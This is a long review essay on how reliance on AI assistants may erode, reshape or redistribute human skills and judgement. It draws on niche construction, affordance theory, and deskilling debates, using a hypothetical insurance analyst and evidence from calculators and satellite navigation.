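# How dependence on AI systems reshapes people, and how reshaped people reshape AI

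## What it means to call an AI system an environment

Artificial intelligence (AI) assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, write and edit text, produce code and carry out longer tasks in response to requests in ordinary language. People who work with an assistant every day come to rely on it, and that reliance may change what they practise, what they can still do alone, and how they decide what to believe. Companies train assistants partly on how users react, so changes in users could in time change the assistants. Some philosophers who study this mutual influence have borrowed their ideas from biologists, who have long studied how living things and their surroundings come to fit each other.

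### Niches and the beaver dam

In *Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, the biologists Richard Levins and Richard Lewontin (1985) rejected the familiar picture of adaptation, in which the environment poses a problem and natural selection finds the solution, so that fish evolved fins because there was water. They compared this picture to filing a key until it fits a lock. Ecologists describe a bird's niche by listing what the bird does, including what it eats, where it nests, and how long it forages in each part of the tree. But if the bird's activity defines the niche, the niche cannot have existed beforehand for a bird to evolve into.

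They also objected, more concretely, that organisms make much of their own environment. A tree's bark is part of a woodpecker's environment, but the stones at the foot of the tree are not. The reverse is true for a thrush that breaks snail shells on stones. White pines in New England cast such dense shade that their own seedlings cannot grow beneath them, so hardwoods replace them. Beavers fell trees, dam streams and live in the resulting ponds.

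A niche, in this view, is the stable pattern of relations between an organism and the parts of its surroundings that matter to it. In *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies*, the philosophers Sabrina Coninx and Guido Löhr (2025) apply the word to people in this sense, with everyday examples such as how someone practises a profession or gets around a familiar place. Evolutionary biologists often use the word more narrowly. *An introduction to niche construction theory* (Laland, Matthews and Feldman, 2016) defines a population's evolutionary niche as the sum of the natural selection pressures acting on it. The broader sense is the useful one for AI because the changes at issue are in skills and beliefs, not in who survives to have children.

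Niche construction is the process by which organisms change their surroundings and so change the pressures they must adapt to. The Oxford biologist John Odling-Smee coined the term in 1988, and Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman set out the theory most fully in *Niche Construction* (2003). All living creatures, they wrote, "partly create and partly destroy their own niches". The theory goes beyond describing nests and burrows because it includes the feedback from the altered environment to the organism.

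An organism's change to its environment matters in evolution only if it lasts, and Odling-Smee and colleagues described two ways it can. One is repetition. A spider's web may not survive the day, but the spider builds another, so over many generations there is nearly always a web for spiders to adapt to. The other is persistence, as when earthworms change the structure and chemistry of soil that later earthworms will live in. Both have counterparts in the use of AI. A conversation with an assistant ends, but the user starts another the next day. When a company rebuilds its procedures around the assistant, the change persists.

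The beaver dam is the standard example because it shows how far the feedback reaches. The biologist Richard Dawkins had already treated such animal structures as "extended phenotypes", expressions of an animal's genes outside its body, and focused on how a dam affects the success of the genes for building dams. Laland and colleagues point out that a dam also changes the selection pressures on many other beaver traits, from social behaviour to vulnerability to disease. These effects last as long as the dam, the lake and the lodge do, which can be longer than the lives of the beavers that made them. Young beavers therefore inherit a lake as well as genes, and the lake may come from beavers other than their parents. Biologists call the altered surroundings that one generation leaves to the next an ecological inheritance.

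In niche construction, neither the behaviour that changes an environment nor the response to that change has to be genetic. Laland and Brown (2006), in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis*, describe the woodpecker finch of the Galápagos, which learns to dig insects out of bark with a cactus spine and so changes which beaks serve it best. Laurel Fogarty's encyclopedia entry *Niche Construction* (2024) makes explicit that in humans the response can also be cultural. The web page *Niche construction in the human sciences* describes mathematical models in which a preference for smaller families follows the spread of a norm in favour of longer education. People pursue schooling, the schooling changes what it makes sense to want, and the birth rate falls without anyone having to intend it.

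### One analyst on four timescales

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an analyst at an insurance company starts every report by asking an AI assistant for a draft.

Coninx and Löhr distinguish three mechanisms of niche construction. An organism can alter its environment, as in building a nest. It can move to a different one, as in migration. Or it can adjust itself, like an animal that shifts its breeding season to match the food supply. The analyst does all three in an ordinary month. She gives the assistant her old reports so that it will imitate the house style, switches to a rival that handles tables better, and learns how to word a request and where drafts tend to go wrong. Laland and colleagues' definition of niche construction names only altering the environment and moving through it. If adjusting oneself also counts, then so does learning, and the category becomes very large.

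Coninx and Löhr also separate four timescales, and the analyst's habit looks different on each.

The shortest timescale, called "microgenetic", is a single task. She has a spreadsheet of claims and a noon deadline. In less than a minute, the assistant returns a draft under five headings. She corrects two figures, cuts a paragraph and softens the conclusion. The assistant has chosen the headings, and she skips the hour she would otherwise have spent first working out what the data show. By evening, the episode may no longer have any effect on her.

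Over a working lifetime (the "ontogenetic" timescale), such mornings add up to a settled pattern. After three years the analyst has a file of saved prompts and a manager who expects two reports a week instead of one. If the assistant then goes offline for two weeks, she can't easily return to her old way of working, because she is out of practice at starting from nothing and her schedule no longer leaves time for it. But she may also have become very good at something new, such as comparing three drafts and spotting the one in which the data is misread. We can't tell from this example which change is larger.

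Over several generations of culture (the "sociogenetic" timescale), practices and institutions change, and newcomers grow into them. The analysts who join the company ten years later find templates, deadlines and a training course all designed around a machine-written draft. They never decided to work this way, and to them it is simply how reports are written. It is their ecological inheritance in the same sense as the young beavers' lake. Coninx and Löhr give a medical example. The mechanical ventilator could keep a heart beating in a patient with no brain activity, which blurred the line between being alive and being dead, and doctors and lawyers had to work with a new concept, brain death. Coninx and Löhr place AI on this timescale too, because it unsettles what people mean by an author or by intelligence.

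The longest timescale, called "phylogenetic", is that of genetic evolution. Dairy farming, for example, favoured genes for digesting milk in adulthood. AI is far too recent for the analyst's habits to have had any such effect.

These timescales affect one another unevenly. Coninx and Löhr argue that a change in a small, local niche may or may not spread to a larger one, while a change in the larger niche always constrains the smaller ones inside it. If the analyst alone takes up the assistant, her company can largely ignore it. If the company takes up the assistant, she has to respond, even if her response is to resign. This is a reason to be cautious about the idea that each user freely decides how much to depend on AI. Coninx and Löhr also judge generative AI (the kind that produces text and images) to be highly disruptive by every standard they apply: how deep the change goes, how many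 areas of life it reaches, how fast it comes, how hard it is to undo and how much it affects people's understanding of themselves. They base this judgment on reasoning from examples rather than on measurement.

### What an environment offers

Niche construction theory describes the loop between organism and surroundings but explains little about what happens when a particular person faces a particular screen. For that, researchers turn to the psychologist James Gibson, who described surroundings by what an animal can do in them in *The Theory of Affordances* (1979). He coined the noun "affordance" for a possibility for action that an environment offers to a particular agent, given what that agent can do. For example, ground that is level, flat, extended and rigid affords support, but whether it is extended and rigid enough depends on the animal. A pond can hold up a water bug but not a horse.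 If the surface is also knee-high, it affords sitting, and the height that counts as knee-high is lower for a child than for an adult.

Gibson proposed that a niche is a set of affordances, which connects the two theories. But he also held that the environment does not depend on the organism for its existence and that there may be niches no animal has yet occupied, which Levins and Lewontin denied. This disagreement hardly matters for an AI assistant, because people made it and keep changing it.

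Gibson was not consistent about what sort of thing an affordance is. In his encyclopedia entry *Affordances* (2024), Anthony Chemero explains that some psychologists treat it as a disposition of the object, like the fragility of glass, while others, including him, treat it as a relation between an animal and a feature of its surroundings. William Warren's founding experiment in 1984 is compatible with both views. He asked people to judge whether they could climb stairs of various heights, and their judgements were correct and varied with the length of their legs. Later work showed that people quickly revise such judgements when their abilities change. The relational view suits the study of dependence better because it allows an affordance to disappear while the object stays the same. For example, a blank page affords writing a report to an analyst who knows how to write one, but no longer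 does if she loses that ability.

Gibson was wary of saying that surroundings do more than permit action. In his example, a postbox affords posting a letter whether or not one has a letter to post, and its special attraction for a person holding an envelope is something separate. *Affordances can invite behavior* (Withagen, de Poel, Araújo and colleagues, 2012) draws on industrial design, architecture and the philosophical study of experience to argue that affordances can also invite action. Chemero explains an invitation as one of the few currently relevant actions that a person notices among the thousands available. This idea departs from Gibson's account and is helpful for describing AI. The analyst's word processor still permits her to compose from nothing, but if its makers chose to have it open with a button offering to write the draft, it also invites her to let the AI write it.

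A more recent theory suggests how accepting this kind of invitation could become routine. *Redefining Affordance via Computational Rationality* (Liao and Holz, 2025) proposes that before acting, people weigh how confident they are that the action will succeed against how much they value the expected outcome, and that they revise both estimates with experience. If that is right, every usable draft makes asking for another seem more worthwhile, while writing unaided can't come to seem more worthwhile because the analyst no longer tries it. Liao and Holz tested the theory by thought experiment, so the mechanism is plausible but not yet established.

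People also misjudge what their surroundings offer. Gibson mentions a man who mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway and walks into it. A fluent paragraph that cites a nonexistent source is a similar hazard, and it may contain no visible sign of the error.

Unlike a door or a floor, an assistant responds to the person using it. Gibson thought that other people and animals offer the richest affordances because they respond in this way, and that these affordances are mutual. A buyer and a seller, for example, each make it possible for the other to trade. Something similar holds for an assistant, whether or not we think of it as a person. It gives an analyst a draft, and her reaction gives the company that runs the assistant data it could train on.

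### Offloading, lost skills and training on reactions

Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to something outside the head, such as a notebook, a calculator or an AI system. The practice is old and not bad in itself. Plato worried that writing would weaken memory, but most people now accept it. An AI system is unusual in how much work it can take over, including the wording, the choice of what to say and the judgement of whether it is any good.

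Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of practice. To detect it, a researcher needs to compare how well a person does a task without the AI with how well the same person did it before. Good work done with the AI's help doesn't show whether the person has lost the skill or kept it.

Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because AI did the work that would have taught it. The recruits face this risk, but the analyst does not, having learned to write reports before the assistant arrived. Never-skilling is also easier to miss, because recruits have no earlier, better performance to compare against. Researchers have to find or create a comparison group of similar learners who did the work themselves.

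Skills are less fixed than these definitions suggest, because the environment affects which abilities make up a skill. Levins and Lewontin imagine a lizard whose body size and choice of haunts together determine how well it catches insects. If the climate warms, size and haunts combine with skin colour to determine how well it copes with heat. The environment has regrouped the same features into a new trait. Writing a report likewise combines reading data, ordering an argument, phrasing it and checking it. With an AI assistant, checking may belong with knowing what to ask for rather than with phrasing. A test of unaided performance measures the old combination of abilities, but we can't tell from a test alone whether that combination is still the one that matters.

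Dependence on an AI system may change people's skills and also their epistemic habits, or routines for searching, checking, trusting, doubting and deciding what to believe. An analyst who used to look up every figure may start looking up only those that seem odd.

Preference learning trains an AI system on people's ratings, choices or other reactions to its outputs. In a common version, people see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to build a program that predicts which answer people will prefer, then adjust the assistant to give answers that the program predicts people will like. The method trains the assistant to match people's preferences, but using the assistant may change what they want or approve of, which is called a preference shift. If the analyst comes to think that a proper report should read like the assistant's,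 her approval will help train a successor that writes that way even more.

### Does the word "niche" add anything?

Some biologists have criticised niche construction from early on. In Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues' *The Niche Construction Perspective* (2014), a group of sceptics and one prominent advocate jointly set out where they disagreed. The sceptics call something an "evolutionary process" only if it changes gene frequencies, as natural selection and mutation do, and niche construction does not do that by itself. The advocate would include anything that systematically biases the direction or rate of evolution. Hardly anyone disputes that organisms change their surroundings, and the outcome of the argument matters little to a study of office workers.

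A different complaint does carry over, which is that the concept of niche construction seems to cover everything. Laland and colleagues call their definition "purposely broad" and concede that, strictly, everything an organism does changes its environment to some degree. The concept becomes even broader when applied to people, because social scientists often drop the requirement that the changed surroundings act back on evolution, and then all of culture is niche construction. The evolutionary biologist Douglas Futuyma has called it "a new label for a wide variety of well-known phenomena". For example, "The analyst altered her niche by adopting an assistant" means only that the analyst adopted an assistant, which could be described just as well in terms of tools and habits.

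Coninx and Löhr reply that the framework is not too permissive so long as it comes with clear concepts and a systematic classification. This is a weak answer, because sorting a category into mechanisms and timescales does not show that anything falls outside it. A better defence starts from criteria that Laland and colleagues report from earlier work. The organism must significantly modify its environment; the modification must change the selection pressures on some population; and, for niche construction to have affected evolution, that population must have evolved in response. If learning and training take the place of natural selection, the criteria become questions about AI that could be answered no. Has the use of assistants significantly altered the conditions of a job or a classroom? Do the altered conditions reward different abilities, or give people less practice in the ones they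 have? Have people changed as a result? A lot of office software, for example, would turn out to have altered the conditions of a job without changing the people who do it.

The word "tool" makes these questions easy to overlook, because people usually talk about a tool as something they pick up, use and put down without being changed by it. "Habit" is better, since it at least locates a change in the person. But neither word covers the manager who now expects two reports a week, or the recruits, who start out in surroundings that somebody else rearranged and may never have had the habit of working any other way. The biological framework contributes the ideas of feedback and inheritance, though its critics are right that both can be described without the word "niche". The framework suggests where to look for evidence that AI does people harm or good, but it doesn't supply any.

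### Three views

People who have studied dependence on AI hold three broad positions. On the erosion view, surroundings full of AI wear down human capacities by depriving people of the exercise those capacities need. The philosopher Avigail Ferdman calls such surroundings "capacity-hostile". In biological terms this would be negative niche construction, in which organisms change their surroundings in ways that harm themselves or their successors. On the adaptation view, people shift their efforts to what AI systems don't do and lose little that matters, much as they did with earlier technologies. On the feedback view, the chief danger is that people and AI systems shape each other in a loop whose direction nobody controls.

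The erosion and adaptation views disagree partly about facts that researchers can test: whether experienced people lose skills they already have, whether learners fail to acquire them, and whether people who rely on AI stop checking what they read. They also disagree about value, since a defender of the adaptation view can grant that a skill has declined but deny that anyone still needs it. The feedback view depends on other facts. Its supporters have to show that changed users alter what AI systems learn to aim at, and that this process could lead to lock-in, a state in which one set of beliefs or values dominates and contrary evidence no longer dislodges it. For all three views, it matters greatly whether the next generation inherits the result and whether anyone can rebuild the surroundings if it turns out badly.

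## The view that AI environments wear away human capacities

People who hold the erosion view mainly blame users' surroundings, rather than laziness, for the loss of ability. Ferdman (2025) gives the fullest statement of the view in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*. She argues that people develop their abilities in response to their surroundings. If the surroundings give them little to practise on, most people will end up less able, and telling them to try harder won't help much.

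### Skills and core capacities

Ferdman accepts that people have always lost skills, often without being worse off. Few people now hunt or weave baskets, and new technology gave them time to learn other things. She thinks even the loss of coding might be harmless. But she thinks it always matters when people lose core capacities, by which she means thinking and judging well, forming moral and caring relationships, creating, and exerting effort towards a worthwhile goal.

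Ferdman's reason comes from Developmental Perfectionism, a theory of the good life that descends from Aristotle. According to this theory, people flourish by developing their capacities and using them competently. She borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, in which a climber and a helicopter passenger both reach the summit of Everest, but only the climber has achieved anything by getting there. By this reasoning, someone who gets a finished essay or a sensible plan from an AI assistant is like the passenger, because they have the result without having developed or used the capacities needed to produce it.

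Ferdman treats the will, or the capacity to exert effort, as a "meta-capacity of sorts" because developing any of the other capacities is difficult and therefore requires it. Willpower is a poor defence against an environment that keeps sparing people effort, partly because such an environment weakens the will they would need to resist it.

### How people acquire a capacity

Ferdman compares acquiring a capacity to learning to play the violin. A skilled player decides when to begin and adjusts as she plays. A habit, by contrast, starts when something in the surroundings triggers it. Someone who acts only when prompted therefore has less skill, in this sense, than someone who starts unprompted, even if their actions look the same.

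Such control comes from habituation, a long process of practising on particular cases, making mistakes and correcting them. Learners also need other people. A good mentor teaches the technique and, over time, brings the learner to share the conviction that it is worth having. Families, colleagues and fellow citizens can do the same on a larger scale. Ferdman wants much of this to happen in person, since voice and gaze help people to recognise one another as moral beings. She grants that people might manage this recognition online, but with much more difficulty. Even this may be too sweeping, since one of her own examples of good surroundings is a library, where readers learn from absent authors.

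Because people learn from one another, the loss of a capacity in individuals can spread through a society. Someone with only a shallow grasp of critical thinking has never learned what mastering it is worth, so they have little reason to seek it. If many people are in that position, newcomers find neither good teachers nor a shared sense that critical thinking matters. They can't easily overcome this through willpower, because they don't know what they are missing either.

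Ferdman calls surroundings capacity-hostile when they offer only a narrow range of affordances for developing and using the core capacities. In her account, people can still practice these capacities, but little there prompts them to. She calls the narrowing "affordance shrinkage" when it is systematic, lasting and so entrenched that people stop looking for ways to compensate.

Automation can wear away human capacities even when each step looks reasonable. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that a person who handles only the exceptions no longer gets the routine practice that handling them requires. Ferdman is concerned that many replacements together, in writing, searching, planning, navigation and entertainment, may leave people with few other places to exercise the same capacities. She does not object to the washing machine, which removes drudgery.

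### The assistant that makes the plans

Ferdman's main example is using an AI system to organise one's life. She cites a 2025 report that ranked "organizing my life" and "finding purpose" second and third among the uses of large language models (the systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants).

Planning matters to Ferdman because it exercises several capacities at once. Following the philosopher Michael Bratman, she divides it into settling, or choosing between options, and coordinating, or fitting those choices together with one another and with other people's plans. Someone considering a career change has to work out what she values, judge what is realistic, consider her family and persist when the first applications fail. If she asks an assistant instead, it can propose a plan, refine it to fit her preferences and remind her of each step. Even if the plan suits her perfectly, she has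 become a plan-follower rather than a plan-former. Ferdman classes this with habit because the assistant's output triggers each action. If the plan fails, the user can also blame the assistant and miss the chance to learn from the failure.

A friend might have given the same advice, but Ferdman argues that asking a friend deepens the friendship and that a good adviser knows when to step back. An AI assistant is always available and keeps offering further help.

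This comparison is weaker than the rest of Ferdman's case. The user did initiate something by asking for a plan, and people who follow a doctor's orders are plan-followers too. Ferdman acknowledges that whether an assistant steps back depends on how its makers design it. She also concedes that using one as a calendar or a sounding board is not harmful in itself, and that handing over planning is fine if it lets people exercise their capacities in other activities. She fears an assistant that serves as companion, moral adviser, life coach and butler all at once, because few other activities would then be left.

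### Moral skills

An older version of the erosion view concerns moral skills. Vallor (2013), in *The Future of Military Virtue*, warned that autonomous weapons could cause the "moral deskilling" of soldiers. The argument starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by practice. Someone becomes honest by telling the truth many times, at first under the guidance of an honest person, and gradually learns whom to tell, when, and how much. Nobody can be reliably virtuous without this skill, though a person can have it and still not act well. A soldier who no longer makes decisions about using force gets no practice in making them with restraint or compassion. Vallor thinks the risk remains even when a human supervises the machine, as one would expect if watching gives less practice than deciding.

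Vallor doesn't assume that machines always deskill people. Computers freed many office workers from filing and copying and gave them more demanding work, so the effect of a particular technology is an empirical question. In Vallor's later example of robot caregivers, which *Rituals and Machines* (2019) discusses, the effect depends heavily on which tasks the robot takes over. A robot that does the most exhausting tasks could leave nurses more time with their patients. If it also takes over conversation and comforting touch, nurses lose the practice through which they learn to care well.

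### Useful today, harmful later

If assistants wear away people's capacities, it may seem odd that people go on using them. Coninx, in *The Dark Side of Niche Construction*, suggests an explanation in an account of negative niche construction. Coninx argues that the test for harm differs with the timescale:

- In a single task, a change is maladaptive if it makes the task harder.
- Over a lifetime, it is maladaptive if it reduces a person's well-being, which includes the ability to lead a fulfilling life.
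- Over generations of culture, it is maladaptive if it makes a society less prosperous.
- Over evolutionary time, it is maladaptive if it reduces survival and reproduction.

The same change can pass one test and fail another. For example, a person who always avoids confrontation gets through each awkward conversation but may be worse off over the years. Similarly, each machine-written draft helps the analyst meet a deadline, but relying on them could harm her in ways she notices only much later.

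These criteria don't always favour the erosion view. Coninx describes an old couple who rely on each other to remember past events and manage their feelings. Each may do worse alone, yet both are better off for it. By the same standard, a drop in the analyst's unaided performance wouldn't be enough to show that the assistant had harmed her, because one would also need to know whether her life had gone worse. Coninx adds that such judgements depend on whose interests are in question, and that they are not moral verdicts.

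### Who can adapt, and who benefits

People also differ in their power to protect their interests. *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* argues that the harm often comes less from the technology than from a lack of resources for adjusting to it. People can adjust by moving elsewhere, but not if they lack money or have relatives to look after. Learning new ways of doing things takes time and access to tools, some of which suit only able-bodied users. Changing the surroundings is hard for anyone acting alone, because other people and institutions have built their routines around the technology. Developers have more power than users because they can alter the product, and users may not even realise that it is changing them.

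An analyst with savings and a rare specialism can leave a company that demands two machine-drafted reports a week, but a trainee with rent to pay probably can't. Ferdman says little about such differences, except that people who grow up with language models may come to rely on them too much. Some people may also benefit from changes that harm others. *Rethinking Disruptive Technologies* notes that assistive technology can give its users surroundings that better fit their abilities.

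This harm can occur without anyone profiting from it, but Timms and Spurrett, in *Hostile Scaffolding*, describe cases in which someone does. They use "scaffolding" to mean anything outside the head that changes the mental demands of a task, such as a slide rule or a month planner. Scaffolding is hostile when it undermines the interests of the person doing the task and serves those of someone else who influenced its design or placement. A confusing calendar isn't hostile merely because a competitor happens to benefit from the confusion.

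The main example is the casino, where players must repeatedly decide whether to stop. Early slot machines had mechanical reels, so a player who watched for long enough could estimate the odds. Later machines choose the outcome with a random number generator and then move the reels to match. A method patented in 1984 maps the outcomes unevenly onto the reels, which makes a jackpot look likelier than it is and produces frequent near misses. Casinos also track every bet. In 2005 the operator Harrah's planned to predict each player's "pain point" and send over an employee with vouchers shortly before the player reached it. Players disliked the interruptions, so casinos found less obtrusive methods, such as sending credits straight to the machine.

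The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubted that this kind of exploitation would be common, because falsifying an underground map, for instance, is a lot of work to mislead one passenger. Timms and Spurrett reply that a casino doesn't need to target individuals, and that phones now give app makers similar control over what users see.

AI assistants fit this account only in part. A service funded by advertising earns more the longer people use it, as a casino does. A company that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing from extra requests, though it does gain if customers feel unable to cancel. A critic would need evidence to call an assistant hostile, showing that dependence harms its users and that the company helped produce the dependence and profits from it.

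In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) offer a less sinister explanation based on neglect. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences by keyword. Among about 18,000 papers from 2025, they found 10 on threats to cognition and mental health. They found none on deskilling in any year from 2022 onwards. They suggest that companies have no economic reason to encourage people to use their products less, and that academic researchers tend to follow the industry's lead. They admit that these explanations rest largely on their own perception. A keyword search can also miss work that uses other terms, and the count does not show whether the neglected harm is real.

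### Does the argument need Aristotle?

Ferdman's claim that losing a core capacity is always bad depends on Developmental Perfectionism, a contested theory. Someone who thinks a good life consists in pleasure, or getting what one wants, can accept everything she writes about practice and affordances and still deny that a contented plan-follower has lost anything. The Everest example won't persuade them, because a helicopter passenger who wanted only the view still got what they wanted.

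Her allies can reply by defending the view on different grounds. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, a 2026 conference abstract, defends only what it calls fundamental skills, mainly those on which individual and collective autonomy depend. These include making informed decisions over a lifetime and sustaining democratic decision-making. Using a robot vacuum cleaner threatens neither, but asking a language model which person to date might. One of its arguments uses the example of an electromagnetic pulse, which would presumably disable the machines people had come to rely on. People with very different ideas of the good life have reason to care about that. *Rituals and Machines* starts instead from Confucian ethics, in which people cultivate virtue through shared rituals and their roles towards others. It too concludes that moral deskilling is not just a problem for individuals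 to solve by choosing better.

But while the value of autonomy is a good reason to protect judgement, it is a much less obvious reason to protect creativity or friendship. The case for keeping people able to make their own decisions is therefore fairly secure, but the case for protecting the rest of Ferdman's list still needs perfectionism or something like it.

### How narrow is too narrow?

Ferdman doesn't say how far affordances must narrow before capacities fail, which even people who accept the whole list need to know. She doesn't specify, for example, how much planning a person can safely hand over, or for how long. She also concedes that handing work over is harmless when people exercise their capacities elsewhere. The missing threshold and this concession make the view hard to refute. If people who use assistants all day do well, a defender can always answer that their surroundings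 weren't hostile.

Many real harms have no sharp threshold, so the erosion view does not need to identify one. Long bed rest weakens muscles, for example, even though nobody can say at which hour the weakening begins. But doctors can measure muscle strength and know roughly how fast it declines. The erosion view needs comparable evidence for judgement or perseverance.

That will be difficult to obtain, because a skill is much easier to measure than a capacity. Suppose doctors become worse at reading scans after months of working with AI. By Ferdman's own distinction, this might be no worse than forgetting how to weave baskets. It would support her conclusion only if the doctors had also become worse at judging in general, or were losing many skills at once and replacing none. Writing shows how hard the distinction is to apply. She lists it among the particular skills, alongside coding and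 navigating, but for many people it is also the main way they practice thinking. Whether they can safely give it up depends on whether they get that practice somewhere else.

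## The view that people adapt and lose little that matters

Defenders of the adaptation view can accept that the analyst will get worse at starting a report from scratch, but they deny that this makes her less capable overall. In the best-known cases of handing mental work to a new tool, people lost a skill but gained something more useful.

### Minds that depend on outside supports

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a person's mind can extend beyond the head. They imagined a man called Otto who has trouble remembering things and keeps what he needs to know in a notebook. He always has it with him, finds things in it easily and believes what he reads there without checking. Clark and Chalmers concluded that the notebook is part of his memory, because it does what memory does for other people. If they are right, it would be odd to take the notebook away to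 measure Otto's "real" memory, and testing the analyst without her assistant could be the same sort of mistake.

An AI assistant differs from the notebook, though. Otto believes his notes automatically, but a sensible user doesn't believe a language model's output that way, because models make errors confidently. For this reason Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, conclude that someone who uses a model well is consulting it, and that the model is not part of their mind in the original sense. Clark, the best-known defender of extended minds, argues by contrast in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that AI systems can in principle become part of a person's thinking. But he also calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", which according to *Doom Researching* (2026) means choosing carefully what to hand over, so that using AI adds to a person's own thinking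 and does not degrade it.

Kim Sterelny makes the weaker, easier to defend claim that most outside supports are scaffolding, which helps people think without being part of their minds. Greenwood (2015) explains in *Is mind extended or scaffolded?* that Sterelny regards extended minds as extreme cases of scaffolding, plausible when, for example, a resource is highly reliable. On Greenwood's account, Sterelny thinks niche construction is a better general framework. Tanesini (2022), in *Scaffolding Knowledge*, describes human abilities as having evolved together with the physical and social surroundings that support them, though she takes this from theorists of cultural evolution and offers no new evidence for it. If they are right, people cannot lose a fully unaided mind, because they have never had one.

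But in a later chapter Sterelny argues that human reliance on cognitive tools depends on our great plasticity, on rich and well-structured surroundings for learning, and on families who support the learning of skills long into adolescence. Each generation has to provide those surroundings and that support again. The long history of successful tools therefore shows that people adapt when others keep teaching them, and an AI assistant that does a pupil's homework may interfere with that teaching.

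### Writing

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who declines the gift of writing because he thinks people will stop exercising their memories and will mistake the appearance of understanding for the real thing. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah (2025), in *The Age of De-Skilling*, thinks the critics of writing had a point. Bards in oral cultures knew whole epics by heart, and writing made that unnecessary. Readers can also accept an argument without answering questions about it, as they would have to in conversation. In return, people got legal scholarship, reliable history and science.

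The fact that few people would reverse this exchange tells us little about how much was lost. Nobody measured memory or understanding before and after writing arrived, and literate people wrote the history and decided what counted as a gain. Socrates also complained that a written text gives everyone the same reply. A chatbot adjusts its reply to the person asking, which makes it better than a book for testing an idea, but also much better at doing the thinking for someone who doesn't want to test one.

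### Calculators

Researchers have tested the effects of calculators in controlled comparisons. Many teachers were hostile to calculators at first, and 72% of respondents to a mid-1970s magazine survey opposed giving them to seventh-graders, according to *A new kind of cognitive tool* (Kelly and Burkell, 2025). *Model for meta-analysis of research in education* (Hembree, 1984) combined 79 research reports containing 529 measured effects. When pupils used calculators alongside traditional teaching, the average pupil got better at paper-and-pencil exercises and problem solving. The exception was Grade 4, when children are nine or ten, where sustained calculator use appeared to damage basic skills.

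Ellington (2000), in *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes*, repeated the exercise with 53 later studies and separated tests that allowed calculators from tests that did not. Only the tests without calculators measure unaided performance. On those tests:

- Paper-and-pencil skills improved among low-ability pupils in all grades and among average high school students.
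- Operational skills, such as carrying out a calculation, neither improved nor declined among average pupils up to grade 8 and high-ability pupils in all grades.
- Problem solving improved in all grades.

Calculator use is the adaptation view's best precedent, but the evidence on its long-term effects is thinner. Ellington had too little data to establish whether pupils kept their skills, and too little even to examine whether they could transfer them. Cambridge Mathematics (2017) describes one primary-school project that had no clear overall effect on pupils' later results, although its pupils were afterwards more likely than others to calculate in their heads. An Australian project improved children's grasp of number, especially place value. There are few such comparisons, and they are harder to interpret because children's access to calculators at home differs, probably with family income.

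The pupils in Hembree's and Ellington's syntheses kept learning arithmetic while they used calculators. The syntheses therefore show that adding a calculator to ordinary teaching does little harm, but not that a calculator can replace practice. Reviewers for the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, rated the evidence on calculators as strong in 2018, but they tied the benefits to lessons that also taught mental and other methods. They advised against daily use in primary school, as the Research School Network notes in *From soundbite to sound practice*. The closest parallel would be a company that gave its trainee analysts an AI assistant and still made them write some reports without it.

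### Satellite navigation

Navigation systems support this view less well, because drivers often start using them without having learned to find their way unaided. Kelly and Burkell rely on a 2024 review by Miola and colleagues, which found that people using satellite navigation generally travel faster, cover less distance and make fewer errors. But those who use it more know their surroundings less well and rate their own sense of direction lower. The reviewers think the influence runs both ways, because poor navigators rely on the device more and so get less practice. Margondai and colleagues also cite a 2020 study in which habitual users had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years. People were not randomly assigned to rely on the device, so other differences between them could explain part of this.

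So the loss is probably real, and most drivers seem content with the exchange. Kelly and Burkell still think it is more serious than the loss from using calculators. A calculator usually does one routine step in a larger problem, while a navigation system takes over most or all of a complex task. Generative AI can do either, since it can proofread a student's essay or write the whole thing. When it writes the whole essay, it takes over critical and creative thinking that the student would otherwise have practiced, which neither older device could do.

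Margondai and colleagues call the idea that this difference makes AI riskier a hypothesis with limited support so far. They contrast it with a meta-analysis of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used everyday technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. That result is evidence against any general theory that using devices harms cognition. It offers less reassurance about AI, because cognitive decline may lead people to stop using computers, and because most of the technology in these studies did not write for its users.

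### Skills and basic abilities

A more precise version of the adaptation view would specify which losses to expect. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills from basic cognitive abilities. A skill is a learned way of doing a particular kind of task well, such as arithmetic or flying an aeroplane. Basic abilities, such as working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and selective attention, are general capacities people use to learn and perform any skill.

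Cash and colleagues expect people who hand a task over entirely to learn it badly or get worse at it, based on a classroom experiment and a study of doctors, among other work. But they think basic abilities may be more resilient than skills, mainly because brain training has failed. People who practise a memory task get better at that task, but the improvement hardly carries over to others. If working memory grew with exercise as a muscle does, hard practice on one task should help with many. A 2022 review they cite concluded that what little change does occur comes mainly from people using their mental resources more efficiently, and much less from their having more. If extra exercise barely improves an ability, exercising it less by offloading work may not weaken it either.

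The last step is doubtful. Ordinary life may already give working memory all the exercise it can use, and brain-training experiments only add to that exercise. Too little could still do harm, just as too little food can stunt a child even though extra food doesn't make a well-fed child taller. To find out, researchers would need to follow people whose mental work had dropped for years. Cash and colleagues list the effects of such prolonged offloading among their open questions.

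Schooling further complicates this view because, as Cash and colleagues acknowledge, it appears to bring modest changes in basic abilities. They cite a 2018 meta-analysis of education and intelligence. Unlike a few weeks of memory games, school lasts for years, begins in childhood and makes many different demands. Dependence on an AI assistant could resemble school in all of these respects. If years of varied mental work can raise measured intelligence a little, handing such work to an assistant for years might lower it. A defender can answer that the changes are modest, and that intelligence tests may partly reward knowledge and habits picked up in class. That reply is fair for adults who have finished school but less convincing for small children, and Cash and colleagues ask whether offloading at that age might do particular harm.

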